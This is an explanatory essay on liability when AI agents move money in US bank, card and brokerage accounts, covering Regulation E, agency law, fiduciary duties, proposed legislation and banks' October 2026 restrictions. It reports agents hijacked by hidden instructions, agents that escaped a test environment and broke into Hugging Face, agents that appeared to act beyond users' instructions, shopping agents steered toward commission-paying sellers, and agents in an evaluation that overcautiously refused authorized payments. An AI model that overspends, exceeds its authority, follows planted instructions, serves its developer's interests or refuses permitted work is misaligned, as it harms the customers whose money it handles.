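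Oddly, this could make the strength of a customer's claim depend on how the money was taken, even when the thief, the trick and the loss were the same. If the hidden instructions made the agent reveal the customer's password and the thief then signed in, the customer would have a strong claim, because they never gave the thief access. If the instructions made the agent send the money itself, the claim would be much weaker.

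### Whether software is a "person"

Lawyers disagree about how much of this is settled. Goodwin considers disputes between customers and their banks "largely settled" in the bank's favor, because a customer who gives credentials to a third party, "human or AI," is responsible for what follows. The Consumer Bankers Association calls the exception's application to AI agents "unclear, at best." Lande warns that banks may end up covering losses from agents' mistakes.

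Part of the uncertainty comes from the word "person", which Regulation E defines as a natural person or an organization, such as a corporation, partnership or estate. Software is neither, so a customer could argue that the exception for a person who received an access device does not apply to an agent.

But the definition of an unauthorized transfer also requires that a *person* other than the consumer initiated it. If the agent is not a person, a court might decide that the customer made the payment using software, as people do when they schedule a bill payment. The transfer would then not count as unauthorized, and the customer would lose even if the exception did not apply.

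A bank could also argue that the relevant person is the company that provides the agent. On this view, a customer who gives the agent a password has furnished it to a corporation, and the exception applies just as it would if the customer had given the password to a co-worker. PYMNTS reports that courts are unlikely to treat an AI system as an independent legal actor and will instead ask whether the company or individual that deployed it authorized its conduct. So the point about personhood probably helps customers most when a thief hijacks the agent, because a court can then treat the thief as the person who initiated the transfer.

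The type of credential could also matter. An access device is something the *consumer* may use to make transfers, which describes a shared password but less naturally describes a token that a bank or card network issues directly to an agent and the customer never handles. The customer could argue that they never furnished an access device, and the bank could reply that approving the token amounts to furnishing one.

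Federal regulators seem unlikely to resolve these questions soon. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Releases Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2026) found no major new consumer protections in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's plans, which are mostly to reconsider, rescind or streamline existing rules. New York may move faster, since Kaitlin Asrow, the acting head of the state's financial regulator, indicated in June 2026 that her department was working out how its existing protections should apply to purchases by agents, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*.

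### Rights that a contract cannot remove

A bank cannot avoid Regulation E by changing its terms of service. The U.S. Code's *§1693l. Waiver of rights* (2024) prohibits any agreement "between a consumer and any other person" that waives a right under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. That wording covers an agent provider's terms as well as a bank's. If a payment made by a hijacked agent counts as unauthorized, a bank could not enforce a clause that made customers bear the first $5,000 of the loss. A contract can still give the customer more protection than the Act does, and a customer can give up a claim to settle an actual dispute.

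The ban protects only the rights that the Act creates. If the exception covers an agent that overspends, the customer has no right to repayment, so a clause putting the loss on the customer waives nothing. A clause in which the customer agrees in advance that everything the agent does is authorized is harder to judge. The bank could defend it as a description of the agent's authority, while the customer could call it a disguised waiver. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting such losses to customers.

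The ban is part of the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so it does not cover credit cards, which have their own statute. It also does not cover securities trades, so it does not affect Robinhood's term that customers assume all the risk of trades by AI agents.

### What the banks want

The Consumer Bankers Association wrote its white paper after a two-day meeting in the fall of 2025 with banks, card networks, AI developers, merchants, regulators and consumer advocates. The association acknowledges that consumers "may be liable for mistakes their agents make" and that these could be costly, but it considers immediate changes to the law unlikely and possibly unnecessary. It suggests that the industry consider private network rules, which would bind developers, merchants and banks.

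Card networks have already begun to write rules for agents. Goodwin notes that Visa requires companies that let agents place orders to register with the network, verify the user's instructions, enforce controls that match those instructions, and keep records. These controls are sensible, and no regulator had to design them. However, following a network's rules does not determine whether a customer who loses money gets it back.

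The white paper also gives reasons to doubt that banks are always the right party to pay. When another company builds the agent, the bank may be unable to tell that an attacker has taken control of it or to explain what it did. A single flaw that made an agent buy the wrong product for everyone could flood the bank with disputes. Some participants doubted that regulators could produce the best behavior by shifting liability. The association's reluctance is unsurprising, since its members would have to pay under a broad duty to reimburse, but it makes a good point about how little a bank may be able to see. Even a bank that can delay an unusual $8,000 transfer can do very little about an agent that misunderstands a request for running shoes.

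One solution is for the bank to repay the customer and then recover the money from whichever company caused the loss. Card payments already work somewhat like this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that the card issuer generally repays an unauthorized charge first and may then pass the loss to the merchant's bank under network rules. A similar rule for agents would spare the customer from working out which of several companies was at fault. PYMNTS reports that a New York enforcement attorney wanted AI providers to bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

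This arrangement would also give banks a reason to check that providers could pay. A bank might accept only agents whose providers had insurance or had put money aside for claims. It could not do that for an agent that signs in with a customer's password, and if it had to repay losses from such agents, it would have a strong reason to block them. Goodwin already tells financial institutions that they can reduce their exposure by restricting or banning agents' use of their payment credentials.

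A duty to repay could also push payments elsewhere. Merchants fund card protections through the fees they pay to accept cards, and the association warns that agents looking for lower prices may use newer payment systems that lack those protections. A customer might save a dollar without realizing that the agent had given up their right to a refund.

### American Express's promise

In April 2026, American Express announced that it would cover some mistakes by AI agents. It called this an industry first. The promise concerned the future, and American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the conditions:

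- The customer must have a US credit card that American Express issued.
- The agent must be registered with the company and connected to its software kit for developers.
- The agent must send American Express a record of what the customer wanted to buy, which the customer has authenticated.
- The purchase must differ from that record.
- The customer must first try to return the item, where a return is possible.

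If a claim succeeds, the company will cover the full price and other reasonable costs that the error directly caused. It may reject a claim when the request was too subjective to check, such as one for the "best" jacket or a "really nice" one. It can also change the terms at any time and had not yet published them in full.

A customer who asked for size 10 shoes and got size 9 would have a good claim once they had tried to return them. A customer whose agent spent $600 despite a recorded limit of $150 would also have a good claim, even though Regulation Z may not protect them. The conditions do not mention hijacking, but a purchase that an attacker caused would presumably also differ from the customer's record.

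The announcement supports the argument that firms will choose their own controls if they have to pay for mistakes. Along with the promise, American Express introduced agent registration, card tokens, records of what customers intended and spending controls in its app. It is unusually well placed to do this because it issues the card, runs the network and deals with the merchant, so it can see the whole transaction.

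The promise is weaker evidence that firms would voluntarily cover ruinous losses. It applies to credit card purchases, where the credit limit already restricts the damage, and not to savings or brokerage accounts. It may also have cost little to make, because the use of agents for purchases was relatively limited at the time, according to Fortune (2026).

### Proving what the customer allowed

A bank may be able to see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorized. Suppose a customer reports that an agent spent $600 on groceries when the limit was $150. The only record of that limit may be in the provider's chat log. The customer may be right, may have forgotten raising the limit the week before, or may be lying to get the money back.

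The Electronic Fund Transfer Act puts the burden on the bank to show that a transfer was authorized. In an ordinary theft, this rule helps the customer, who cannot easily prove that they didn't make a payment. It may do little for a customer who uses an agent, because if the exception applies, the bank only has to show that the customer gave the agent access, which the customer will usually admit.

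Credit card issuers must make a reasonable investigation before holding a customer liable. The CFPB suggests comparing the charge with the customer's previous purchases and checking where the goods went. Those checks work well against a thief who ships a television to another state, but they are less useful against an agent that overspends, because it is likely to use the customer's favorite shop and send everything to the customer's home.

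Better records would make these claims easier to decide. Goodwin advises providers to keep a retrievable record of what the customer reviewed and authorized, when, and under what conditions. It considers a voice prompt or a checkbox insufficient. Signed mandates could serve as this evidence, and American Express requires something similar before it will pay.

But if a bank receives such a record before the payment and can read a $150 limit well enough to decide a claim, it can also refuse the $600 charge, leaving nothing to repay. For amounts and payees, reimbursement and limits set in advance therefore need much the same information. Repayment is more useful for mistakes that become clear only later, such as shoes that arrive in the wrong size, and for losses that occur within a limit.

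### Whether repayment makes customers careless

People who know someone else will pay for a loss may take fewer precautions. A customer guaranteed full repayment might connect an agent to all their savings when an account holding $500 would do, or approve payments without reading them.

Regulation E already deals with a version of this problem. A bank cannot use a customer's negligence to increase their liability, so a customer who writes a PIN on their debit card is still protected by the liability caps. Slow reporting, however, can increase the customer's liability. This is sensible because customers are well placed to notice a strange payment and tell the bank, while the bank is better placed to detect and block fraud. The same division suits agents fairly well, since most customers could read an alert about an $8,000 transfer but hardly any could spot a hidden instruction in an invoice.

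A deductible would preserve more of the customer's incentive to be careful. If customers bore the first $100 of every loss, a household whose agent makes ten $20 mistakes a year would pay for all of them, so it would have a reason to give clearer instructions or choose a better agent. The firm would not have to process claims for those mistakes, but it would still repay $99,900 of a $100,000 loss.

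False claims are probably harder to deal with than carelessness. Goodwin expects that some customers will dislike what an agent chose and report it as a failure of delivery or acceptance. A $100 deductible discourages this for cheap items, but someone who regrets an $800 coat could still gain $700 by blaming the agent. Firms that cannot check such claims will either pay too many or reject honest ones. The UK has tested how serious these problems are by requiring banks to repay many victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending the money themselves.

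## The case for relying on the duties firms already owe

A third view is that a firm should have to pay, or face a penalty, only when it has broken a duty to its customers, whereas a duty to reimburse makes it pay even if it did nothing wrong. Supporters of this view see little need for new law, because companies that handle other people's money already owe duties of care, loyalty and honest disclosure, whatever technology they use. A broker that sells the wrong shares cannot excuse itself by blaming a clerk or, on this view, its software.

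The pace of change is a good reason to prefer broad duties to detailed rules. Robinhood went from admitting outside agents to building its own within months. A rule for outside agents written over the summer of 2026 would have covered only the product from that spring, but a duty to take reasonable care applies to both products without amendment.

Broad duties can also cover harm that a limit misses. Suppose a customer lets an agent spend up to $500 a month, and it spends $450 on a poor insurance policy because the insurer pays the agent's developer a commission. The payment is within the cap and goes to an honest company, but if the developer owed the customer a duty of loyalty, it would have broken that duty. A firm that has installed a required cap may also feel it has done enough, but a duty of care would require it to respond when it learns of a new kind of attack.

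Regulators can also use general law against unfair contract terms. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) also reports that regulators are scrutinizing banks' terms on agents, and they did not need a statute about agents to do so.

### What an investment adviser owes

Investment advisers, firms paid to advise on securities or manage portfolios, have some of the strictest duties in finance. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an adviser is a fiduciary, meaning it must put the client's interests ahead of its own. Its duty of care requires it to learn enough about a client's finances and goals to give suitable advice. Its duty of loyalty requires it to avoid conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

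The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has already applied these duties to software. A robo-adviser is a registered investment adviser that manages portfolios using software with fixed rules, usually after the client fills in an online questionnaire. The SEC's staff published guidance for these firms in February 2017. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *SEC Division of Investment Management Issues Guidance Update for Robo-Advisers* (2017) explains that robo-advisers have the same fiduciary obligations as every other registered adviser, including full and fair disclosure of all material facts.

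Morgan Lewis' *SEC Weighs In on Robo-Advisers Disclosure, Suitability and Compliance Obligations* summarizes the guidance. The staff suggested that firms disclose what the algorithm does, what it assumes and when a person might override it. They were concerned that a questionnaire used to judge suitability might collect too little information or let contradictory answers pass. A client who needs the money next year but asks for maximum risk, for example, should get a follow-up question. For compliance, the staff suggested that firms test the code before using it and monitor it afterward.

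A&O Shearman's *US Securities and Exchange Commission Issues Guidance Update and Investor Bulletin* (2017) notes that the staff accepted there might be a variety of ways to do all this. Supporters of existing duties want that flexibility, and much of the guidance would suit an adviser that uses an AI agent. But an agent would be harder to test than a robo-adviser. A robo-adviser's fixed rules give the same portfolio for the same answers, so a tester can check them one by one. An agent's response may change with the wording of a request or because of a sentence hidden in a web page.

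Clients also have limited power to enforce the 1940 Act. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that they can sue under it to cancel an advisory contract and recover their fees, but not their investment losses. They must pursue those losses through state law or arbitration, and otherwise rely on the SEC to enforce the Act. The SEC has penalized several robo-advisers.

### Self-directed accounts

A broker has far fewer duties in a self-directed account, where the law treats the customer as making every investment decision. The broker must carry out orders accurately, seek the best price reasonably available and deal honestly. Since 2020, it has also had to act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends an investment, but this duty does not cover investments the customer chooses without a recommendation.

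Suppose a retired teacher has $100,000, and an AI agent puts all of it into one small drug company. A drug trial fails and the shares fall 70 percent. If an advisory firm ran the agent in a managed account, the firm chose the investment and would find it very hard to show that it suited someone living on her savings. If the teacher connected the agent to a self-directed account herself, the broker executed a valid order at a fair price and probably owes her nothing. The software, the trade and the $70,000 loss could be identical either way.

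Courts have accepted this result even when the losses were very large. In *de Kwiatkowski v. Bear Stearns* (2002), a wealthy customer lost $215 million betting on the dollar, and a jury awarded him $111.5 million because his broker had failed to warn him adequately. A federal appeals court threw out the award, holding that a broker ordinarily has no duty to monitor an account in which the customer makes the decisions, or to give continuing advice about it.

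That rule makes sense for an experienced speculator who picks his own trades, but much less for someone who tells an agent to "invest my savings" and then stops checking. She has left nearly every decision to the agent, but the law may still treat her as having made each one. Robinhood's terms, under which customers assume the risk of trades by AI agents, are consistent with classifying such trades as self-directed.

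Agents that a broker builds are harder to classify. If a customer tells the agent to buy $100 of an index fund every Friday, it is only carrying out an order. If the customer asks it to find promising companies and it buys shares in three, the customer could argue that the broker recommended those shares or was managing the account. The broker could reply that the customer chose the strategy and kept control. A firm therefore has a reason to design and describe its product so that the customer appears to be in charge, even when hardly any customers will exercise that control.

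### When an agent's act binds its user

Agency law sets out when one person's act legally binds another, called the principal. Suppose a customer tells an AI agent to buy $1,000 of an index fund, but it buys $10,000 of a single stock. If the agent were a human assistant, a court would have three ways to decide whether the trade bound the customer.

*Actual authority* is the power the principal gave the assistant, including whatever the assistant could reasonably understand from the principal's words and conduct. Permission to buy a fund therefore includes permission to pay the ordinary trading fee, but not to buy $10,000 of another stock. A court cannot ask what software reasonably understood, so it would probably look at the customer's instructions and settings.

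*Apparent authority*, an outsider's reasonable impression that the agent is authorized, could still bind the customer. The credit card rules also take this impression into account. If the customer had connected the agent to the account and the broker knew of no limit, the customer may have to accept the trade. If the broker had been told of the $1,000 limit, it could not reasonably have believed that the agent was free to spend $10,000. How a customer communicates a limit can therefore change who bears the loss, even if no computer enforces the limit.

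*Ratification* is approval after the event. A customer who learns of an unauthorized purchase of shares can reject it, but one who knows the facts and keeps the shares to see whether they rise may have ratified the trade. The rule stops customers from keeping unauthorized trades that make money and rejecting those that lose it. It could be hard on customers whose agents trade all day, because a broker that sends a notification of every trade could argue that a customer who stayed silent had accepted them all, including those the customer never read about.

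When a human assistant exceeds their authority, the principal can sue the assistant for any loss caused by the disobedience, and an outsider whose deal falls through can sue because the assistant wrongly claimed to have authority. Nobody can sue software, so the loss stays with the customer or the outsider unless one of them has a claim against the provider.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, not as an agent. If the program malfunctions, the legal consequences are the same as for any other tool. On that approach, the $10,000 trade may be the customer's own. Federal law on electronic contracts does not settle the question, because it recognizes deals made by "electronic agents" only where their acts are legally attributable to the person concerned.

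A customer would usually be better off if a court treated the provider as its legal agent, because a company can owe duties of care and obedience and can pay damages. But an agency relationship requires both sides to consent, and a provider will say that it agreed to supply software, not to act for each user.

Even a court willing to enforce existing duties has to know whose software acted. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine an agent that starts seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' agents to speed up a home internet connection. Months later, the FBI asks who gained access to a defense contractor's network, and nobody can tell which agent made the decision. They call the task of tying each act to a responsible human "thin" identification. Without it, a customer might prove that some agent broke a duty and still not know whom to sue.

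### Companies and agents outside the rules

Critics of relying on existing duties object that many of the companies that build agents do not owe those duties. A bank or registered adviser answers to a financial regulator, but the developer of a general-purpose agent may not. A developer that charges for choosing a particular customer's investments looks rather like an investment adviser, but it would argue that it sells software for many purposes and leaves the decisions to the user. Whether US market regulators have authority over such a company is unsettled.

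The gap in existing duties matters most for loyalty. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) warns that developers may steer agents toward their own interests, and that there are no requirements or standard methods for disclosing such conflicts. A developer that is paid when its shopping agent chooses a particular hotel may not have to tell users, although an adviser paid to recommend a fund must tell its clients. The brief proposes a duty of loyalty for agents that deal with consumers, particularly in areas such as finance and health care.

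Banking guidance also has gaps. Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal banking agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. Banks must still comply with consumer law and operate safely. But the 2017 guidance was useful because it turned a general duty into questions a robo-adviser could check before anyone lost money. A bank deciding whether to let an agent move $40,000 has no such list. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has urged the Treasury to develop rules for agents in financial services, according to Biometric Update's *US senator’s draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*.

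### The AI AGENT Act

Warner has also proposed placing duties on agents, regardless of who builds them. He introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on July 21, 2026. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists him as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and Warner would have to introduce it again.

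The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), a June discussion draft of a bill, is mainly about competition. It would require large online platforms to let customers use outside agents, which would have to meet certain duties. It defines a "custodial user agent" as software that a user has expressly authorized to deal with a large platform in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner." A large platform is one with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. The definition includes personal finance services, but the threshold would leave out most banks and brokers.

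Under the draft, a custodial user agent must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It may not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause reasonably foreseeable harm or depart from the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It may pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission, and that agent then has the same duties. No contract or form of consent can waive these requirements, so a provider could not escape them by putting all the risk on the user in its terms.

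The agent must also keep real-time records of what it does and give them to the user on request, except for records the user has told it to delete. These records would help a customer show that an agent ignored an instruction, but they might not settle a dispute. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The provider has a record of the instruction, the shop has a record of the order and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task. The bill does not expressly require records that can be matched across companies.

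Enforcement would fall to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers across most industries. Providers would have to register with the commission, which could deregister those that broke the rules and count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines. These powers are better suited to frequent misconduct than to a rare disaster. The draft requires providers to take reasonable measures to ensure that their agents comply, but it attributes the agents' own violations to the provider only when there is a "pattern or practice," and one agent emptying one account may not qualify.

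The bill also leaves the main question about losses unanswered. It does not settle when an agent legally binds its user, or how customers, sellers, platforms and providers should divide a loss when an agent acts without authority (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). It is written for agents that use a separate connection, and does not deal with an agent that takes over the user's browser and appears to the platform as the user. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* observed that the draft's technical prerequisites were not yet in place.

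It may also be hard to tell whether software meets a fiduciary's standards. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* tests agents against legal duties in 47 scenarios. In some, the model was so cautious about exceeding its authority that it refused requests it was authorized to carry out. Refusing an authorized request, such as paying the rent, also fails the user. The test's 47 scenarios are also far too few to reveal a one-in-10,000 failure.

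### The attorneys general's letter

State officials want Congress to act more broadly. On September 24, 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general, from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa, wrote to congressional leaders. The letter came after agents that OpenAI was testing in July escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *26 state attorneys general call on Congress to rein in AI* (Tyson, 2026) reported that the group wanted to ensure that "AI agents cannot enact grave harms" and warned of a threat to the financial system.

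The letter gives some support to both sides. *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the attorneys general as saying they are already working to hold AI companies accountable under existing state laws, but that federal oversight is urgently needed. They asked for oversight of safety testing and international cooperation on the pace of AI development. *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that they also wanted Congress to preserve state AI laws and let states enforce any federal ones. None of these requests would determine who repays a customer whose agent overspends.

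A week later, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, used a hearing to promote a planned bill that would make technology firms liable for attacks by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described his position as at odds with much of his party and the White House, so new federal duties may be slow to arrive.

### Public registries of permissions

A national register could make existing law work better without changing anyone's duties. Arbel and colleagues propose one that would link each AI-run business entity to a human owner and list the digital keys its agents use. An agent would sign its request, and a bank or shop would check the signature against the register in a fraction of a second. The entry could also show the limits of the agent's authority, such as a $100 limit on purchases it can approve.

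The register would largely remove the argument about apparent authority, because a shop that could easily have looked up a $100 limit would struggle to claim that it reasonably believed an agent could spend $400. An injured customer or shop could also use the register to find out whom to sue. The entity could hold property and pay damages itself, although one with few assets would raise Shavell's problem of an injurer who cannot pay.

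A fully public register would show thieves which agents can move the most money. Luitel suggests keeping individual tasks more private by giving each one a short-lived reference that only the companies involved can see. The reference would be tied to a signed record of what the user allowed, which the shop would check before completing the sale.

Either system depends on wide adoption. An agent that signs in with its owner's password presents no credential of its own to check, and Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary adoption will not be enough. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that the AI AGENT Act would put in charge of technical standards, began work on agents' identity and permissions in February 2026. Luitel notes that the agency's proposed first effort covers agents working inside organizations and leaves those from untrusted outside sources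 for later. The later group would include a customer's shopping or trading agent, which moves between companies.

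## The case for barring outside agents or having a person approve

Supporters of the most restrictive view would let agents read accounts but have a person release the money until three problems are solved. When a payment instruction arrives through a customer's login, the bank often can't tell whether the customer, an agent or a thief sent it. The bank also has no register of what the customer allowed, and lawyers disagree about who bears the loss if the money goes missing.

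The best argument for barring outside agents is that a bank can reverse that decision more easily than it can reverse a payment. If it waits a year to admit them, its customers lose some convenience and perhaps some interest, but if it lets an agent wire $100,000 to a thief, it usually can't get the money back. Waiting is also more attractive when the odds of disaster are unknown. An insurer could price a one-in-10,000 chance, but agents haven't been moving deposits long enough to show whether the chance is one in 10,000 or one in 500.

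Two industry leaders at the June conference that American Banker covered said banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. On this view, a human approval makes up for the missing controls. Customers would keep much of the benefit in the meantime, because an agent that can only read an account can still notice that the customer is about to overdraw and work out which transfer would prevent it.

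Barring agents and requiring approval are different policies, though people often defend them together. If a bank bars agents from its payment systems, the customer has to open the bank's app and enter the agent's suggested transfer by hand. If the bank only requires approval, the agent can prepare the transfer and the customer just confirms it. Requiring approval is more convenient, but the bank has to build a connection that accepts drafts from software.

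### What the banks blocked in October 2026

Meta launched Muse, an AI agent for personal tasks, in September 2026. Users can connect their bank accounts to it through Plaid, a company that passes account data from banks to apps. Within weeks, three of the largest US banks announced restrictions on outside agents.

JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors on October 13 that admitting just any outside agent would be "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan." *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that the bank refuses access when it detects an agent using a customer's credentials. It still supports data sharing that customers authorize through open banking intermediaries such as Plaid. Dimon said the bank was building its own tools to protect customers, and *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes the restriction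 as lasting until those tools are ready.

Citigroup does not let outside agents log in to customer accounts or make transactions directly on its digital platforms. According to Albu, Citigroup said it did this to protect customers' accounts and information. Customers can still give certain open banking providers limited, read-only access.

Bank of America was more concerned with liability. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said in an interview that a person should authorize any transfer out of an account. He did not want customers complaining that an agent had moved their money and they didn't know why or where it had gone, according to 财联社's *美银、花旗出手，限制AI Agent* (2026). The bank is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out with their developers who should be liable for a payment that AI authorizes. Approved connections can still read balances.

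PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported that the brokerage Charles Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week, and Mills reported that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents too.

The evidence behind the security argument is mixed. Mills's sources said that some agents had appeared to act independently of their users' instructions and some had contacted banks' call centers. But Reuters could not immediately verify the detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. Hong also describes a criminal campaign in which three AI agents allegedly helped breach at least 27 organizations and steal more than 600,000 card records. Criminals were using those agents, and a bank would not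 have stopped them by blocking its customers' shopping assistants.

Bank of America's argument about liability is easier to confirm, because the law is unsettled. It also implies that the restriction could be lifted once there is agreement about who pays. Albu reports that regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, and that officials think the law may need to clarify both how customers authorize an agent and who is liable when something goes wrong. But if Congress takes several years to clarify this, a temporary restriction will last just as long.

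### Account terms that put the loss on customers

In November, several banks changed their terms for cases where an agent gets into an account anyway. *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Citi's updated user agreement makes customers responsible for what agents do on their behalf. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) reports that the bank treats everything such an agent does as the customer's own act, even if somebody has hacked the agent. PNC and Citizens also made changes, after JPMorgan and Bank of America.

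Under Wells Fargo's new terms, which took effect on November 24, customers are responsible for AI agents (PYMNTS, 2026, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*). Bank of America emailed customers a milder warning in October. The bank asked them not to share usernames or passwords with AI assistants and said they could be responsible for what followed, subject to applicable consumer protections (Keverenge, 2026, *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*).

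Under the harshest reported term, Citi may treat a thief's transfers as authorized if an agent exposed the customer's login, according to *Banks warn customers* (Mark, 2026), a blog post that draws on reporting by TechCrunch. If a thief took $40,000 and the customer reported it the next day, the customer could bear the whole loss under this term, compared with $50 if the transfers counted as unauthorized under Regulation E.

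A customer who never meant to give the thief access has a fairly strong claim under federal law, and a bank cannot make customers waive their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. Citi would have to argue that the customer authorized the transfers by giving the agent access. Mark thinks it is unsettled whether the new terms can get around Regulation E, and Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers for financial firms expect agents to test consumer law and lead to litigation.

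Mark also says customers should keep written proof if they revoke an agent's access. This is good advice whatever happens to the terms, because liability under Regulation E depends on when the customer told the bank. A customer who disconnects an agent in the agent's own app on Monday without telling the bank may still be liable for a transfer it makes on Wednesday.

The inquiries by California and other regulators, which PYMNTS reported in early December, concern whether such terms are unfair. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that harm. States can apply their own tests.

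The hardest part to settle will probably be whether the harm is avoidable. A bank can say that its customers avoid the risk entirely by keeping their passwords to themselves, and that it warned them to do so. That answer is reasonable when a customer gives a password to an unknown app that promises free money, but weaker when a customer connects a well-known company's agent and an attacker exploits a flaw the customer could not have found.

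The terms are also hard to reconcile with the banks' safety argument. Blocking an agent prevents a loss, but making the customer pay only shifts the loss and gives the bank less reason to improve its detection.

### Whether banks are protecting their deposits

Critics suspect that banks want to keep agents out because agents would move customers' money to accounts that pay more. The average US checking account pays 0.1 percent interest. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned that AI assistants could automatically move idle cash into accounts paying between 3.3 and 5 percent. A household that moved $10,000 would earn an extra $320 to $490 a year.

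Albu sets out Slok's estimate of the cost to banks. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold about $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, equal to 16 percent of their liabilities. Paying 3 percent on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings.

The estimate is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast. It assumes banks would pay interest on the whole $1.6 trillion, but households need some cash on hand for bills, and businesses hold part of the money. If only a quarter of it had to earn 3 percent, the cost would be about $12 billion, which is still enough to influence a bank's policy.

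According to Albu, the banks themselves told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products with higher yields, although the reasons they gave the public were security and liability. The worry about deposits has some merit because banks use low-interest deposits to fund loans. Slok argued that if every household used an agent to find the best rate, the loss of those deposits would become a problem for the whole financial system. But that is an issue for bank regulators, separate from protecting customers from faulty agents.

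PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan is building a service called Smart Cash to move customers' spare cash automatically. This suggests that the bank doesn't object to software moving deposits when it controls the software. A critic would call that favoring its own product. The bank could fairly answer that it can test its own software and knows who is responsible for it, neither of which is true of an outside agent.

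A bank can profit from a sensible precaution, so a commercial motive doesn't make the security argument wrong. The details of a restriction are better evidence of its purpose. A transfer to the customer's own savings account at another bank is much less dangerous than a payment to a stranger, because the customer still owns the money afterward. A bank worried mainly about theft would have little objection to such transfers once it had confirmed who owned the other account, while a bank worried mainly about losing deposits would resist them most of all. Under Moynihan's stated principle that a person should authorize a transfer before the money leaves, an agent could draft the transfer and the customer could approve it.

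If a person must approve this kind of transfer, the household spends a few seconds and keeps the $320. A complete ban costs more, because many people never get around to moving the money themselves, even when they know that their checking account pays nothing. The household with $110,000 would pay about $26 a year to eliminate its risk, so it should accept that risk for an extra $320. On the same assumptions, it should refuse only if the yearly chance of disaster were above about one in 800. A complete ban therefore makes sense for that household only if agents are much more dangerous than in the earlier example, or if it has very little idle cash.

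### Whether people read what they approve

Approval protects customers only if they notice bad requests. A household whose agent makes 1,000 payments a year would get nearly three requests a day, almost all of them harmless. Most people would start tapping "approve" without reading, as traders have done with warnings on far larger orders.

When Anthropic introduced an automatic mode for its coding agent, Claude Code, in March 2026, it reported that users approved 93 percent of the agent's requests for permission. An Anthropic study from February 2026 found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they may have switched from checking each step to watching the work as a whole. That is a sensible way to supervise code, which a programmer can usually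 restore, but it works badly for a wire transfer because the money may be gone before the user interrupts.

However, a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If an agent gets 1 percent of its payments wrong, a customer who catches every mistake approves 99 percent of them, and a customer who reads nothing approves 100 percent. To find out whether approval works, a bank would have to measure how many bad requests its customers approve, for example by occasionally sending them a harmless fake.

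Research on web browsers gives some idea of how people might respond to requests to approve an agent's payments. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million browser security warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70 percent of warnings about insecure connections, while Firefox users clicked through 33 percent. In both browsers, people clicked through fewer than a quarter of warnings about malicious software and phishing. Browser warnings are not payment requests, and many of the connection warnings were false alarms, but the figures suggest that people do stop for some warnings and that a warning's design and subject make a large difference.

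Even a careful customer needs an approval screen that the agent does not control. Otherwise a hijacked agent could label a payment to a thief as "electricity bill" or press the approval button itself.

Requiring a person's approval makes a large loss less likely but no smaller, as does using a more reliable agent. When Scalable Capital, a German bank and broker, opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August 2026, it required users to approve trades and barred the assistants from making payments or withdrawing money, Hong reports. A customer who carelessly approved a trade could end up with a bad investment, but the agent could not send the account's cash to a thief.

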